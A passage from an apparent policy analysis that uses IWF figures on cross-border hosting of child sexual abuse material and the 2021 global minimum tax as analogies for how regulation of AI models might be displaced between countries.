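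Hosting has also moved around. In 2013, North America had 54% of the material and Europe and Russia 37% (UK Safer Internet Centre's *100,000th milestone for Internet Watch Foundation* (2013)). In 2025 the EU alone had 63%, and large changes can happen within a year:

| Country | Pages in 2024 | Pages in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 25,180 | 87,959 |
| Netherlands | 83,037 | 33,788 |
| France | 2,091 | 20,475 |
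| Germany | 4,448 | 18,401 |
| United Kingdom | 987 | 951 |

The Netherlands lost 49,249 pages and Bulgaria gained 62,779, or about 1.27 for each page lost. That ratio would be a displacement rate only if the Dutch sites had moved to Bulgaria. The IWF thinks that fast removals probably explain the Dutch fall and that a few sites account for the Bulgarian rise, but it does not say whether those sites came from the Netherlands.

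Some sites move from country to country. The IWF's *Charity raises alarm over surge in level of child sexual abuse imagery* (2025) describes one that reached Poland after facing action in more than ten other countries. Other operators exploit Britain's reputation by registering a British company with only a correspondence address while renting server space abroad, so investigators first trace the site to the wrong country.

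The shares also vary with the organisation counting. The IWF put 29% of the material in the Netherlands in 2024, while INHOPE put 59% there, according to *A record number of two and a half million URLs* (2025) from NMHH, Hungary's media regulator.

Domain names offer a better test of displacement because the IWF counts the names used by sites that sell the material, whatever their ending (such as .com or .cc). The IWF's *Domain Analysis* reports that the number ending in .cc fell from 719 in 2024 to 34 in 2025, while the total fell from 2,554 to 1,876. Names with other endings rose by only 7, from 1,835 to 1,842. Dividing that rise by the fall of 685 in .cc names gives a displacement rate of about 0.01.

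The IWF does not give a cause for the fall, which would be an excellent result if cooperation had produced it. Its analysts may also have missed new sites. Sellers can change domain endings when they need to: the IWF lists 133 site names that have moved between endings 514 times in total. When a registry (the company that runs an ending) works with the IWF, it can suspend names quickly, as the .xyz registry does.

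Like this material, AI models can easily be copied to a host in another country, so a fast hotline in one country would probably get them removed from that country's servers but not from servers elsewhere. Cooperation on AI models also has a weaker legal basis. Hotlines for this material can usually rely on a ban wherever the server is, but many countries have no law against a model of an adult actress. Many companies that host this material do not know what their customers have stored, whereas CivArchive links to banned models on purpose.

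### The global minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to a global minimum tax, which tackles displacement in another way. Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. If a subsidiary pays less, the parent company's country can collect the difference. If that country does not, other countries where the group operates can.

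Suppose a company can report €100 million of profit either at home, where the tax rate is 25%, or in a tax haven with a rate of 5%. Using the haven once saved it €20 million. Under the minimum tax, the home country now collects another €10 million, which cuts the saving to €10 million. The company no longer gains by moving its profits if lawyers and the offshore structure cost €12 million, but it still gains if they cost €8 million. The minimum tax therefore reduces the incentive to shift profits without removing it. The example leaves out an allowance for staff and buildings.

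A tax haven can refuse to take part and keep its low rate, but other governments will collect the money. Bermuda responded by introducing a 15% tax on large multinationals from 2025.

The best-known figures for the tax's effect are forecasts. In January 2024 economists at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that led the negotiations, estimated that it would cut profit shifting by about half and raise $155–192 billion a year. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, had estimated in 2023 that loopholes would cut the extra revenue from nearly 10% of corporate tax receipts to less than 5%. Companies did not have to file their first returns under the rules until mid-2026, so there has been little time to measure how they responded.

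The tax has since become somewhat weaker. In June 2025, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main top-up rules. The wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026. American groups still pay a top-up where the host country charges one, as Bermuda now does, but if a low-tax host doesn't, other countries can no longer collect it instead.

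Governments could use the tax's method for large AI companies, which also have offices and customers in many countries. If a company's home country did not enforce a common safety rule, other countries could enforce it against the company's local business, so companies would gain less from having their headquarters in a permissive country. However, a second government can collect missing tax in full, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The forums and archives that received much of the displaced material are too small and have too few foreign offices for such a rule to reach them. The United States, which won an exemption for its multinationals, is also home to most of the largest Western AI companies.
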